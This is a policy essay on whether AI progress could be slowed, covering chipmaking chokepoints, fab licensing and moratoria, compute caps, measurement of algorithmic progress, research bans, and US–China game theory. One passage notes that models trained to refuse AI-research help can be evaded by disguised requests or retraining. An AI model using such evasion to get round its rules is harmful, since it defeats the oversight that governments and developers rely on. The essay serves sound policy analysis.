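Five governments therefore have authority over nearly everything in the table, and Japan could be a sixth because its companies supply much of the wafer silicon and light-sensitive coatings. The United States' authority extends furthest, because it claims the right to restrict foreign-made chips if their makers used American software or tools. The Dutch government has to approve exports of ASML's machines, and nobody can make the most advanced chips economically without those machines or their equivalent.

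There are more factories than companies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) refers to dozens of highly advanced fabs, and TSMC is adding more in what *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) calls an unprecedented expansion. TSMC's American commitments now total $265 billion, which will put more of its production directly under American law. Terafab, Elon Musk's chip project in Texas, may also enter the industry, and TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, has said that TSMC might work with it (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab*, 2026).

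China is the main obstacle to slowing chipmaking worldwide. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes fairly advanced processors without EUV machines, though at higher cost and in smaller numbers. Export controls have kept SMIC behind the leading chipmakers, but any worldwide limit would need the Chinese government's consent.

### Gwern's case for regulating fabs

*Slowing Moore's Law* starts from the idea that a large network is easiest to control at its narrowest point. Chips go into countless products, but when Gwern wrote, fewer than 14 companies made most of the chips. Governments could therefore slow computing by regulating a small number of factories, without watching every programmer.

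Gwern argues that regulation would still slow chipmaking if it scattered the industry into small fabs, because companies concentrated production to get the far cheaper and better chips that large volumes allow. Small fabs would produce expensive chips and improve slowly. A large secret fab is hardly plausible. Fabs draw tens of megawatts of power and can contain 40 miles of pipe for purified water, and Intel expected one of its projects to take about 10.5 million hours of labour. Illegal drug laboratories, by contrast, survive because they are small and use chemistry that is often a century old.

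He also compares chips to nuclear weapons. Only a handful of states have nuclear weapons, although many people in the 1940s expected them to spread to every country that could afford them. Newcomers' designs have mostly been crude. He concludes that governments can control a technology more easily at its cutting edge than decades later, when it has become simple. But the comparison makes chips look easier to control than they are, because nuclear weapons have almost no buyers outside governments, while a limit on chips would hurt every electronics company and most of its customers.

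Gwern's claim that chipmaking is concentrated has held up well. He cited a count of five leading-edge manufacturers, and there are now three. But he attached several caveats to his argument.

He did not claim that slowing chipmaking would be a good idea. A slowdown would put a floor under the price of processing power, which would be worst for poor countries and cheap devices, and slower economic growth leads to deaths. His immediate interest was also narrower than today's, because he wanted to know whether governments could delay brain emulation, which needs an enormous amount of hardware, relative to AI designed from scratch.

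He also noted that Moore's law had held steady for decades while governments subsidised chipmaking and no major war reached the countries that made chips. Since nobody had seriously tried to slow it, he considered its steadiness weak evidence of how well it would survive an attempt. He thought China very unlikely to join such an effort. Berglas, who had earlier proposed a moratorium on faster computers, no longer believes that restricting hardware can work.

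### What the Thailand floods did to disk prices

Gwern's main evidence that an interruption can set computing back comes from hard disks. In October 2011, floods in Thailand struck a region with about a quarter of the world's hard disk manufacturing capacity. Shipments fell 29% that quarter, according to *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods* (Eddy 2012).

Kryder's law is the disk version of Moore's law, and Gwern took it to mean that the price of storage halves every year. In March 2011 he bought a 1.5-terabyte disk for $51, equivalent to $102 for three terabytes. A year later the cheapest three-terabyte disk cost $200, and by August 2012 the price had fallen to $150. He then predicted prices for the next two years by assuming that the old rate of improvement would resume from the new, higher price, without catching up to the earlier trend.

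The table gives the price of three terabytes. Its third column is a recalculation with a slower version of Kryder's law.

| Date | Gwern's prediction | Prediction at the measured pre-flood pace | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | $113 | $126 | $134 |
| August 2013 | $75 | $111 | $129 |
| March 2014 | $56 | $93 | $100 |
| August 2014 | $38 | $83 | $91 |

Gwern's predictions missed mostly because of his version of Kryder's law, though he took the misses as a sign that he had underestimated the slowdown. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014) gives the original claim as slightly more than a doubling of density every two years. At Backblaze, a backup company that Gwern quotes, the cost per gigabyte fell by 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, which means it halved about every 2.3 years. The observed prices are only 6 to 16% higher than they would be at that rate.

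So from August 2012 disks improved at nearly the old speed, but from a much worse starting point, and disk makers never made up the lost time. In March 2014 three terabytes cost about what Gwern had paid three years earlier, and roughly 2.4 times what the earlier trend implied. *Storage roundup July 2012* (DSHR's Blog, 2012) had forecast that 2014 costs would be at least double the pre-flood expectation. Backblaze, which buys in bulk, needed two years to get back to its September 2011 cost.

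Between January 2015 and January 2017, Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell by only 26%, about half the pre-flood pace. The flood is a poor explanation for this lasting slowdown, because production had recovered by late 2012.

Mergers fit the timing better. In spring 2011, months before the flood, Western Digital agreed to buy Hitachi's disk business and Seagate agreed to buy Samsung's, which cut the number of manufacturers from five to three. *Disk Drive Mergers vs. Kryder's Law* (DSHR's Blog, 2011) predicted that the mergers would make prices fall more slowly, because the remaining manufacturers could raise their margins and had to pay for an expensive change of recording technology. DSHR's Blog (2012) reported that margins had jumped from the low single digits, and attributed this to both the flood and the lack of competition.

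Whether the hard-drive mergers slowed innovation is less clear. *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2019) found that after its merger Seagate spent more on research, filed more patents, and released more new products at a lower cost per gigabyte. The results for Western Digital were mixed, though China's competition authority had made it keep the business it had acquired separate for two years. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) followed the industry as it shrank from a dozen companies to three, and found that innovation rises with competition at first and then levels off.

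The mergers were probably a symptom of the slowdown as well as a cause. The next recording technology was extraordinarily hard to manufacture, which slowed progress and gave companies a reason to combine. Buyers were also moving from desktop computers to devices that use flash memory. On this reading, the flood caused a single delay of two or three years, and the slower pace afterwards came from expensive technology, weaker competition and a shrinking market. If chips behave in the same way, a short interruption would delay progress without slowing it afterwards. A regulator who wanted a permanently slower pace would have to keep making the next generation of chips less profitable.

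### Subsidies, taxes, licences and quotas

The mildest measure is to end subsidies, which would reduce the money for research and new fabs. Other countries could check this by reading budgets, though hidden tax breaks and cheap state loans are harder to spot. Ending subsidies would have little effect on TSMC, the leading company. In 2024 the American government awarded it $6.6 billion in grants for Arizona, about 2.5% of what TSMC has since committed there. Weaker companies depend more on subsidies. Cutting public funding for basic research might have a larger effect still, but only after ten years or so, because a new idea can take that long to reach a fab.

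A tax on compute would immediately raise the price buyers pay, though by less if sellers with large profit margins absorbed part of the tax. Governments could collect it from the few companies that sell AI chips and check it against sales and customs records, as they do for fuel or tobacco.

AI chips have recently doubled in price-performance every 1.7 years, so a fixed tax that doubled their price would set buyers back by 1.7 years and then have no further direct effect on the pace of progress. To halve the rate of improvement that buyers see, a government would have to keep increasing the tax so that the taxed price rose by 22% a year relative to the untaxed one. After ten years, chips would cost more than seven times their untaxed price. Few legislatures would vote for such an increase every year, though the revenue could be used to compensate people harmed by the tax.

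Requiring a licence for each new fab could limit future capacity. Fabs are very hard to hide, and Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to watching for new ones. They think restricting the supply of critical machines and materials would take more work. Licensing would take years to have an effect, since a fab takes several years to build and companies would presumably keep the right to finish those already under construction. The licence would also have to cover upgrades. Otherwise companies could install new machines in old buildings, or use existing lines to make more AI chips and fewer other chips.

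Production quotas would act sooner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes them as part of a "Compute Pause Button", a system for preventing training runs above an agreed amount of computation. The system would also build limits into chips and track chips, critical components and large cloud customers. The authors acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready.

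Under one proposal, the chipmaking countries would agree on how many high-performance AI chips the world may produce and divide the total among their manufacturers. Each manufacturer would need a licence to make the chips and would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof record. Inspectors would compare the record with the factory's output and shipping data, much as medicines regulators audit drug plants. A company that cheated could lose its licence or its access to lithography machines. Because a wafer takes only a few months to process, a lower quota would reduce supply within the year.

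The proposal borrows from American quotas on controlled drugs and from OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. The drug quotas are based on estimates of legitimate medical need, but there is no agreed estimate of how much AI computing the world legitimately needs. OPEC's members often produce more than they promised. Quotas would also have to limit total computing power rather than the number of chips, or they would allow more computing with each better generation of chips.

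Inspections also carry risks. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* summarises a 2024 paper by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, who agree that concentration makes hardware easier to regulate. They warn that reporting rules could leak commercial secrets, and that companies might use the state's new power over computing for their own ends. The second risk seems especially real with quotas, because a producer that already has a quota profits when rivals can't expand.

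### The Chip Production Moratorium

The most severe measure is to pause all production of AI chips worldwide, which Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call a Chip Production Moratorium. The rationale is that nobody may yet have built enough hardware for dangerous AI.

The main attraction of slowing chipmaking is that rival states could check it. Satellite images and electricity use can show whether a fab is running, whereas inspecting what a data centre is computing is difficult and intrusive. The authors give each measure a preliminary grade for technological readiness. Verifiably shutting down fabs gets "high", meaning it faces no technological hurdles. Inspecting fabs that are still operating gets "medium", meaning it needs significant effort. Checking that new chips contain the right built-in controls gets "low", because that technology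 lacks even working prototypes.

The paper cites forecasts, made in or before 2025, that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. At the tenfold rate, computing power would reach about 1.8 times today's level after six months, 3.2 times after a year and 10 times after two years. A freeze on chipmaking today would hold it at its current level, which is 56%, 32% and 10% of what it would otherwise be at those points. Few other measures could limit computing power so much so fast. If growth has followed that forecast since the paper appeared in July 2025, a freeze in December 2026 would leave about five times as many chips running as a freeze at publication would have.

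Existing chips would still run, however. If 5% failed each year and none were replaced, more than three quarters would still work after five years. Their owners could also use them differently. A developer that increased its share of the world's AI chips from 5% to half would have ten times its present computing power, as much as two years of normal growth would give it at a constant share. It could also train for twelve months instead of three.

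Better algorithms would increase every developer's effective compute, even if the stock of chips stayed fixed. At the lower estimate of a threefold gain each year, effective compute would reach nine times today's level after two years, and the gains would make up for a missing hundredfold increase in hardware in a little over four years. At the higher estimate of a tenfold gain each year, making up for it would take two years.

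These calculations are hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips or algorithmic research. The suggestion could still be right if dangerous AI needs far more than a hundred times today's hardware, or if algorithmic progress slows sharply once researchers stop getting more chips for experiments, but neither can be relied on. A moratorium alone seems more likely to delay dangerous AI by several years.

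The freeze would also make AI chips scarcer and more valuable each year, which would increase the reward for making them in secret or persuading a government to reopen a fab.

### Whether phones could be spared

A shutdown that satellites can verify would also stop production of phone chips, because the same fabs make both phone and AI chips. TSMC offers one version of its 3-nanometre technology, N3P, for both phones and high-performance computing, and another, N3X, tailored to high-performance computing. Satellites cannot tell whether a fab is making phone processors or AI processors.

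Governments could also separate AI chips from ordinary ones by controlling which designs a fab makes. A fab prints each design with its own set of masks (the stencils for the circuit pattern), so its operators always know what they are making. Barnett and colleagues mention inspections to ensure that a fab makes only authorised designs. Fabs could then keep making phone chips, but inspectors would have to work inside operating fabs, which the researchers rate as less ready to implement than a shutdown. A moratorium that spares more ordinary computing is also harder for rivals to trust.

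Limiting parts that phones don't use may be easier. Leading AI chips need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which phones don't use. Al Ramiah and colleagues list the equipment for making both among the things to track. High-bandwidth memory has three main suppliers and advanced packaging has one dominant supplier, so a limit on these parts could hold down the number of top AI chips without affecting phone processors. Phones might even get cheaper at first, since manufacturers could use the freed memory capacity to make ordinary memory chips.

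Companies would look for ways around the restrictions. Developers could link large numbers of gaming or laptop chips, which is slower and wastes power but becomes more attractive as AI chips become scarce. Designers would also make chips that fall just below any legal threshold, as Nvidia did when it made weaker chips for China to comply with American export rules. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold, which would cover more ordinary products each time. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of controls on consumer computers as "low".

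A government cap on AI chips would eventually affect phones too. TSMC attributes its high spending in 2026 to demand for AI and high-performance computing, and most of that money pays for technology that later phones will also use. Under a cap, phone buyers would have to cover more of the cost of each new generation of that technology, or wait longer for it.

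## Whether algorithmic progress could be slowed

Better algorithms could make up for a freeze on chipmaking within a few years, so a lasting slowdown would probably have to hold back algorithms too. Slowing algorithms would be harder than closing fabs. Governments would struggle to tell whether they were succeeding, because nobody can measure algorithmic progress well.

### Measuring the gains

Researchers infer the rate of algorithmic progress by comparing models of different ages. The simplest method, as Epoch AI describes it, is to pick a level of capability and see how quickly the computation needed to reach it falls. If the least computation used to train a model at that level fell from $10^{24}$ operations one year to $10^{23}$ the next, algorithms improved tenfold. But few models are at any one level, and developers often keep their training computation secret, so a single pair of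 models can give an absurd answer. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training computation, which works out to a 244-million-fold gain per year.

The alternative is to fit a statistical model to data from many AI models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, close to the 2.5-fold gain in image recognition. The original 95% interval was 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold, but Epoch AI reports that newer data widened it to 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The method also assumes that every lab has equally good algorithms at any given time, which is false and could make the estimate wrong by a large factor.

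Central estimates of algorithmic progress in language models now mostly fall between threefold and 16-fold a year, with error bars that stretch from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The results also depend on the type of average used. MIRI's 60-fold figure is an average across capability levels, weighted by its author's judgement, while Epoch AI lists the median from the same work as 16-fold. All these studies largely exclude improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching models to reason at length, because developers publish little about the computation involved. Threefold and tenfold are still reasonable working figures, but the true rate could lie outside that range.

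### Gains that appear only at scale

If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe, since the two designs aren't very different. Better training data could explain much of the gain. For example, a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation.

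In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without certain innovations to measure how much computation each one saved. The innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total, partly because the savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but models that combined the innovations improved only 7.9-fold. They estimated from other research that the untested innovations would add less than another tenfold. Scale could explain much of the rest.

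They traced much of the missing gain to the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales. Extrapolating from their experiments to the largest training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very uncertain, though, because the experiments stopped at about $10^{18}$ operations and the 2023 runs were a hundred thousand times larger.

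If this is roughly right, the ideas that gave the biggest developers a gain in the thousands over the decade would have given a developer confined to small training runs less than a hundredfold gain. Gains from better data may not depend on scale in this way. Epoch AI points out that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain by scale.

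### Why ideas are harder to control than fabs

Satellites can spot a fab but not an algorithm. An algorithm may be a page of mathematics or a few dozen lines of code, which anyone who has it can copy for free. A government can close or reopen a fab, but it can't make people forget a method. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) therefore rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of the world's AI chips as only difficult to reverse.

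Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that tens of thousands of people could make such discoveries. Counting only technical staff at frontier companies gives thousands, while counting every software engineer gives tens of millions. Most of the people who could make these discoveries don't need anything an inspector could easily find. Many experiments fit on a single server with eight AI chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably locate every such server in the world.

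### What compute caps would have prevented

Researchers need some computing power to test their ideas, so a strict enough limit on it should slow them down. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to find out how strict the limit would have to be.

The study starts from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024 with unusually detailed accounts of their training. Barnett listed 36 innovations that the developers had used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The list includes innovations inherited from earlier versions of the two models and does not depend on how often other researchers cited each one.

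For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total computation used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it and, where possible, recorded the capacity of the hardware. The transformer took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine innovations took almost no computation, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check that they work without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. One method of splitting a model across many chips used the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022.

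The table counts how many innovations on Barnett's list used no more computation than a given cap, and splits them by date.

| Cap on total operations | All 36 innovations | The 22 from before 2023 | The 14 from 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 14 (39%) | 12 | 2 |
| $10^{21}$ (roughly GPT-2's training run) | 18 (50%) | 15 | 3 |
| $10^{22}$ | 24 (67%) | 19 | 5 |
| $10^{23}$ | 29 (81%) | 21 | 8 |
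| $10^{24}$ | 36 (100%) | 22 | 14 |

Caps on hardware give similar results. Barnett could determine what hardware was used for 23 innovations. Seven used the equivalent of one H100 or less, 13 used no more than five, and 20 used no more than a hundred. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out about half of the 23.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers under a cap would also use compute more efficiently than those in the study, who had no reason to conserve it. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or leave their chips running for longer.

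Other features of the study make caps look weaker than they would be. Published papers seldom report failed experiments, and the first paper on an idea often leaves others to show that it works at scale. The study also excludes everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish, and all work on improving models after pre-training.

The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. A cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed 15 of the 22 older innovations but only three of the 14 newer ones. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, Barnett finds that the computation used to develop a typical innovation grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach $10^{24}$ operations in 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress. It isn't clear how much of this growth was necessary. Researchers may have run bigger experiments because the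 remaining ideas required them, or just because they had the chips.

The counts also treat every innovation as equally valuable, although some are worth more than others. A cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed researchers to invent the transformer but not to run the experiments that showed how to balance model size against data, which took about $10^{23}$ operations. If Gundlach and Fogelson's team are right, most of the transformer's benefit would also have been unavailable until somebody could train a large model. Under a long-lasting cap, researchers might therefore accumulate ideas whose value nobody had seen, and developers would benefit from all of them at once when the cap ended.

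### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

A lab's overall progress depends on thousands of experiments, most of which fail. Some economists and AI researchers therefore think that computing limits progress much more than a list of successful papers suggests. Much of this debate concerns what happens when AI systems take over the research and the number of researchers explodes while the number of chips stays the same. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the argument with a standard formula from economics:

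$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of algorithmic progress, $K$ is the computing available for experiments, and $L$ is the amount of thinking that human or AI researchers do. The weight $\alpha$ determines how much each input matters, and Forethought sets it to one half. $\rho$ measures how easily one input can replace the other.

If $\rho$ is negative, each input needs the other. As $L$ grows, the term $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero and drops out of the formula, which leaves a ceiling:

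$$Y_{\max} = \alpha^{1/\rho} K$$

With $\rho = -0.2$ and $K = 1$, the ceiling is $0.5^{-5} = 32$, so even unlimited numbers of perfect researchers could make progress at most 32 times as fast as today. The table gives the pace for several values of $\rho$, with today's pace as 1. The last column uses the same formula to give the pace if computing were cut by nine tenths and the researchers stayed the same.

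| $\rho$ | 10× the thinking | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | Ceiling | Same thinking, 90% less computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.18 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 0.24 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none | 0.32 |

On these assumptions, a cap on experiments that removed 90% of the computing would cut the pace of progress by at least two thirds in every row. The rows differ much more once AI does the research. If a government removes 90% of the computing while automation multiplies the thinking a thousandfold, progress runs at about half its present pace with $\rho = -0.4$, but about 50% faster than now with $\rho = -0.2$.

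Economists' estimates of $\rho$ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and −0.4 comes from American manufacturing. Forethought thinks AI research probably falls between −0.2 and 0, for several reasons. The estimates come from industries in which the ratio of workers to machines varied about twofold, and extrapolating to changes of a thousandfold or more is mostly guesswork. They also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Eight AI researchers in one survey guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best in their company, which is more than the maximum speedup possible if $\rho$ were −0.4.

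Forethought's most interesting reply is that algorithmic progress depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of computing. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can object that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that a lab can run no more of those than before. Forethought replies that such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good reply if algorithmic progress is separate from scale, but a much weaker one if much of the measured progress came from ever larger training runs.

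Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024, and they used how far the labs shifted their spending towards computing to estimate the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. This is above 1 when computing and researchers can readily replace each other, and 0 when adding one is useless without adding the other. Their basic model gave an estimate of 2.58. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing, the estimate was indistinguishable from 0.

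So the data fit both sides of the argument. There were only 27 observations, and the two economists had to assume that every lab always spent a third as much computing on research as on training. Forethought put the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10 to 40%. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who expects stronger bottlenecks, puts the chance of something similar at about 15%. A limit on computing would therefore probably slow human researchers considerably, but nobody knows how much it would slow automated ones.

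### Restricting the research itself

If limits on computing aren't enough, governments could restrict the research directly. Barnett and colleagues list four ways to do this, two of which they rate as technically ready: tracking where leading researchers are and whom they work for, and requiring AI models to refuse to help with such research. The other two, banning particular lines of research and monitoring researchers' computers, would take significant further effort.

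The hardest question about the ban is what it should cover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes keeping restrictions as narrow as possible, so that they cover work that makes general AI more capable but not work on specialised AI. However, it is often impossible to know in advance which work will make general AI more capable. One method in DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2014, when researchers were trying to speed up chemical simulations of combustion on graphics chips. The method that many language models use to split text into tokens came from machine translation. A rule broad enough to cover both would also cover much of computer science.

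Scher leaves open what to ban and lists 28 ways to check that people comply. Many are already used in other fields. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does with 10 to 30% of the fines it collects, or place permanent inspectors inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators have done at American power plants since 1978. AI systems could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect its other secrets. Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods, so that a secret project that found a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster couldn't use it on the large monitored ones.

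Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut frontier AI research effort to between 1 and 10% of its previous level, mainly because most people and investors obey the law. Such a cut would matter even if enforcement were imperfect. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, a tenfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would shrink to about 26%. The loss could be smaller if, as in chip research, some of the work is duplicated. If progress varied with the square root of effort, algorithms would still become about twice as efficient each year.

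Secrecy would slow the spread of ideas more than their discovery. Labs already keep many methods secret, but an algorithmic secret is often small enough for an employee to remember. Scher notes that foreign governments may already have stolen some. Secrecy also makes inspection harder, because inspectors have to find out what a lab already knows before they can tell whether it has learned anything new.

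Instructing AI models not to do this research may become the most important control, because automated researchers can work where no human expert is present. Companies can train a model to follow such a rule and can block suspicious requests. But users can disguise their requests, and anyone with a copy of the model can retrain it to ignore the rule. Scher considers preventing companies from building models that can automate AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data. That would also make the models much worse at programming, one of the main things people pay for. Scher also warns that a government could use many of these controls for political repression.

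### Cryptography and nuclear weapons

American governments have twice tried to control technical knowledge on a large scale, with different results.

In the early 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so companies could usually sell only weakened versions abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread to other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Supporters printed the source code as a book, which the export rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. A federal court held that source code was a form of speech, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

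The controls delayed the use of strong encryption in mass-market products. For years, many people outside the United States used web browsers with encryption that a determined amateur could break. But the controls didn't stop anyone who wanted strong encryption from getting it.

Secrecy hadn't kept the underlying ideas from being discovered elsewhere either. British intelligence worked out public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but academics in the United States discovered it independently within a few years.

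Nuclear secrecy has been stricter and lasted longer. Scher explains that the Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret by default, a doctrine known as "born secret". The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the government block publication of patent applications that might harm national security. But getting the nuclear material was probably a bigger obstacle to building a bomb than secrecy. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design within three years. They would still have needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes large, conspicuous plants to make.

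Algorithms resemble encryption more than bombs, because they have millions of legitimate users and anyone with suitable computers can use a new one immediately. The closest equivalent to a bomb's plutonium is a large cluster of AI chips, so restrictions on research would work best alongside control of the chips. The restrictions would also become less effective each year, because every improvement that got past them would reduce the number of chips a violator needed, whereas even a better bomb design still requires plutonium.

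### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume a fairly steady trend. Events in October 2026 showed that AI can also produce large theoretical advances with almost no warning.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which two computer scientists proposed in 1999, concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. Faster methods were known, but under the hypothesis every method must take at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were also hard.

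OpenAI's AI proved it false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, the new algorithm's running time is, apart from a much smaller factor,

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so no fixed $c$ works. Anthropic had found its own refutation. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, or about a hundred long books, in the process. Two other researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's announcement. To work, a ban on publishing the result would have had to cover at least two companies and take effect before the announcement.

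The algorithm is useless in practice. Even ignoring the constant hidden in the formula, the exponent for a million variables is about 97% of $n$. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's settings that the algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods programmers now use for such problems.

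Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, but there is no sign yet that the latest method for multiplying them will make training cheaper. The time needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows as $n^{\omega}$. The best known value of $\omega$ fell from about 2.371 in August to 2.25 in October, when OpenAI's models found the new method. OpenAI then proved in November that 2.25 is the best possible, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Earlier methods with low exponents were faster only for matrices far larger than anyone uses, and AI chips still rely on versions of the schoolbook method, for which $\omega$ is 3.

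These results also came from the kind of research that depends least on experiments. A computer can check a proof without training a model, but researchers have to train one to learn whether a new training method works. And according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's models solved fewer than 10% of the problems they were given before an earlier release that month, though that still came to 372 major open problems. A sudden breakthrough in mathematics is therefore only weak evidence that a sudden thousandfold gain in training efficiency is near.

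AI is also getting better at experimental research, though more gradually. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well models choose machine-learning experiments by comparing the computation they use with what human experts would need to get the same results. On these small tasks, experts would have needed only 3% as much computation as GPT-4, a model from 2023, but 2.3 times as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). If that advantage carries over to larger experiments, a cap on computation would limit AI researchers less than human researchers, who would need more than twice as much computation to get the same results.

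## Whether rival states would accept a slowdown and keep to it

A country that closed its fabs or restricted its researchers would gain little safety if a rival carried on. The United States and China matter most because they have nearly all the leading AI companies. Neither can stop the other by passing a law, so a slowdown depends on whether both would agree to one and on what each would do if it suspected the other of cheating.

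### The fear of slowing alone

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, models the problem with simple games. Two countries each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A country loses one unit by building. If it builds while the other holds back, it takes everything the other has, worth ten units. If either country builds, there may also be a catastrophe in which each loses ten units. The table gives the average result for country A, then for country B.

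| | No risk of catastrophe | 50% risk | Certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A builds, B holds back | 9, −10 | −1, −10 | −11, −10 |
| Both build | −1, −1 | −6, −6 | −11, −11 |

If there is no risk of catastrophe, country A does better by building, whether or not country B builds. A gains 9 instead of 0 if B holds back, and loses 1 instead of 10 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. If catastrophe is certain, neither has any reason to build. If the risk is 50%, each does best by doing what the other does, so each would hold back if it were sure the other would, but neither wants to hold back alone.

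Grace made these numbers up, and points out that human extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times the research budget. If the loss is 100 units, a country whose rival holds back should build only if the risk is below about 8%, compared with 45% in the original game. But with either figure, a country whose rival is building should still build at any risk up to 90%, because it faces the same catastrophe whether or not it joins in. Greater fear of AI can therefore remove a country's reason to break a slowdown first, but a country that thinks its rival is building would still have reason to build. To keep to a slowdown, each country needs to know that the other has really stopped.

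This result depends on the assumption that a second builder adds no risk. If racing makes both sides careless, a country can gain by holding back alone. In Grace's more detailed model, countries divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of one country's safety work also helps the other. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts everything into speed. The country still does best by putting everything into safety and letting the rival win, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more to it than a chance of winning.

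The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 20% and the other at 2%, the second will be tempted to build even after the first has stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by MIRI researchers, acknowledges that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### Chips and carbon emissions

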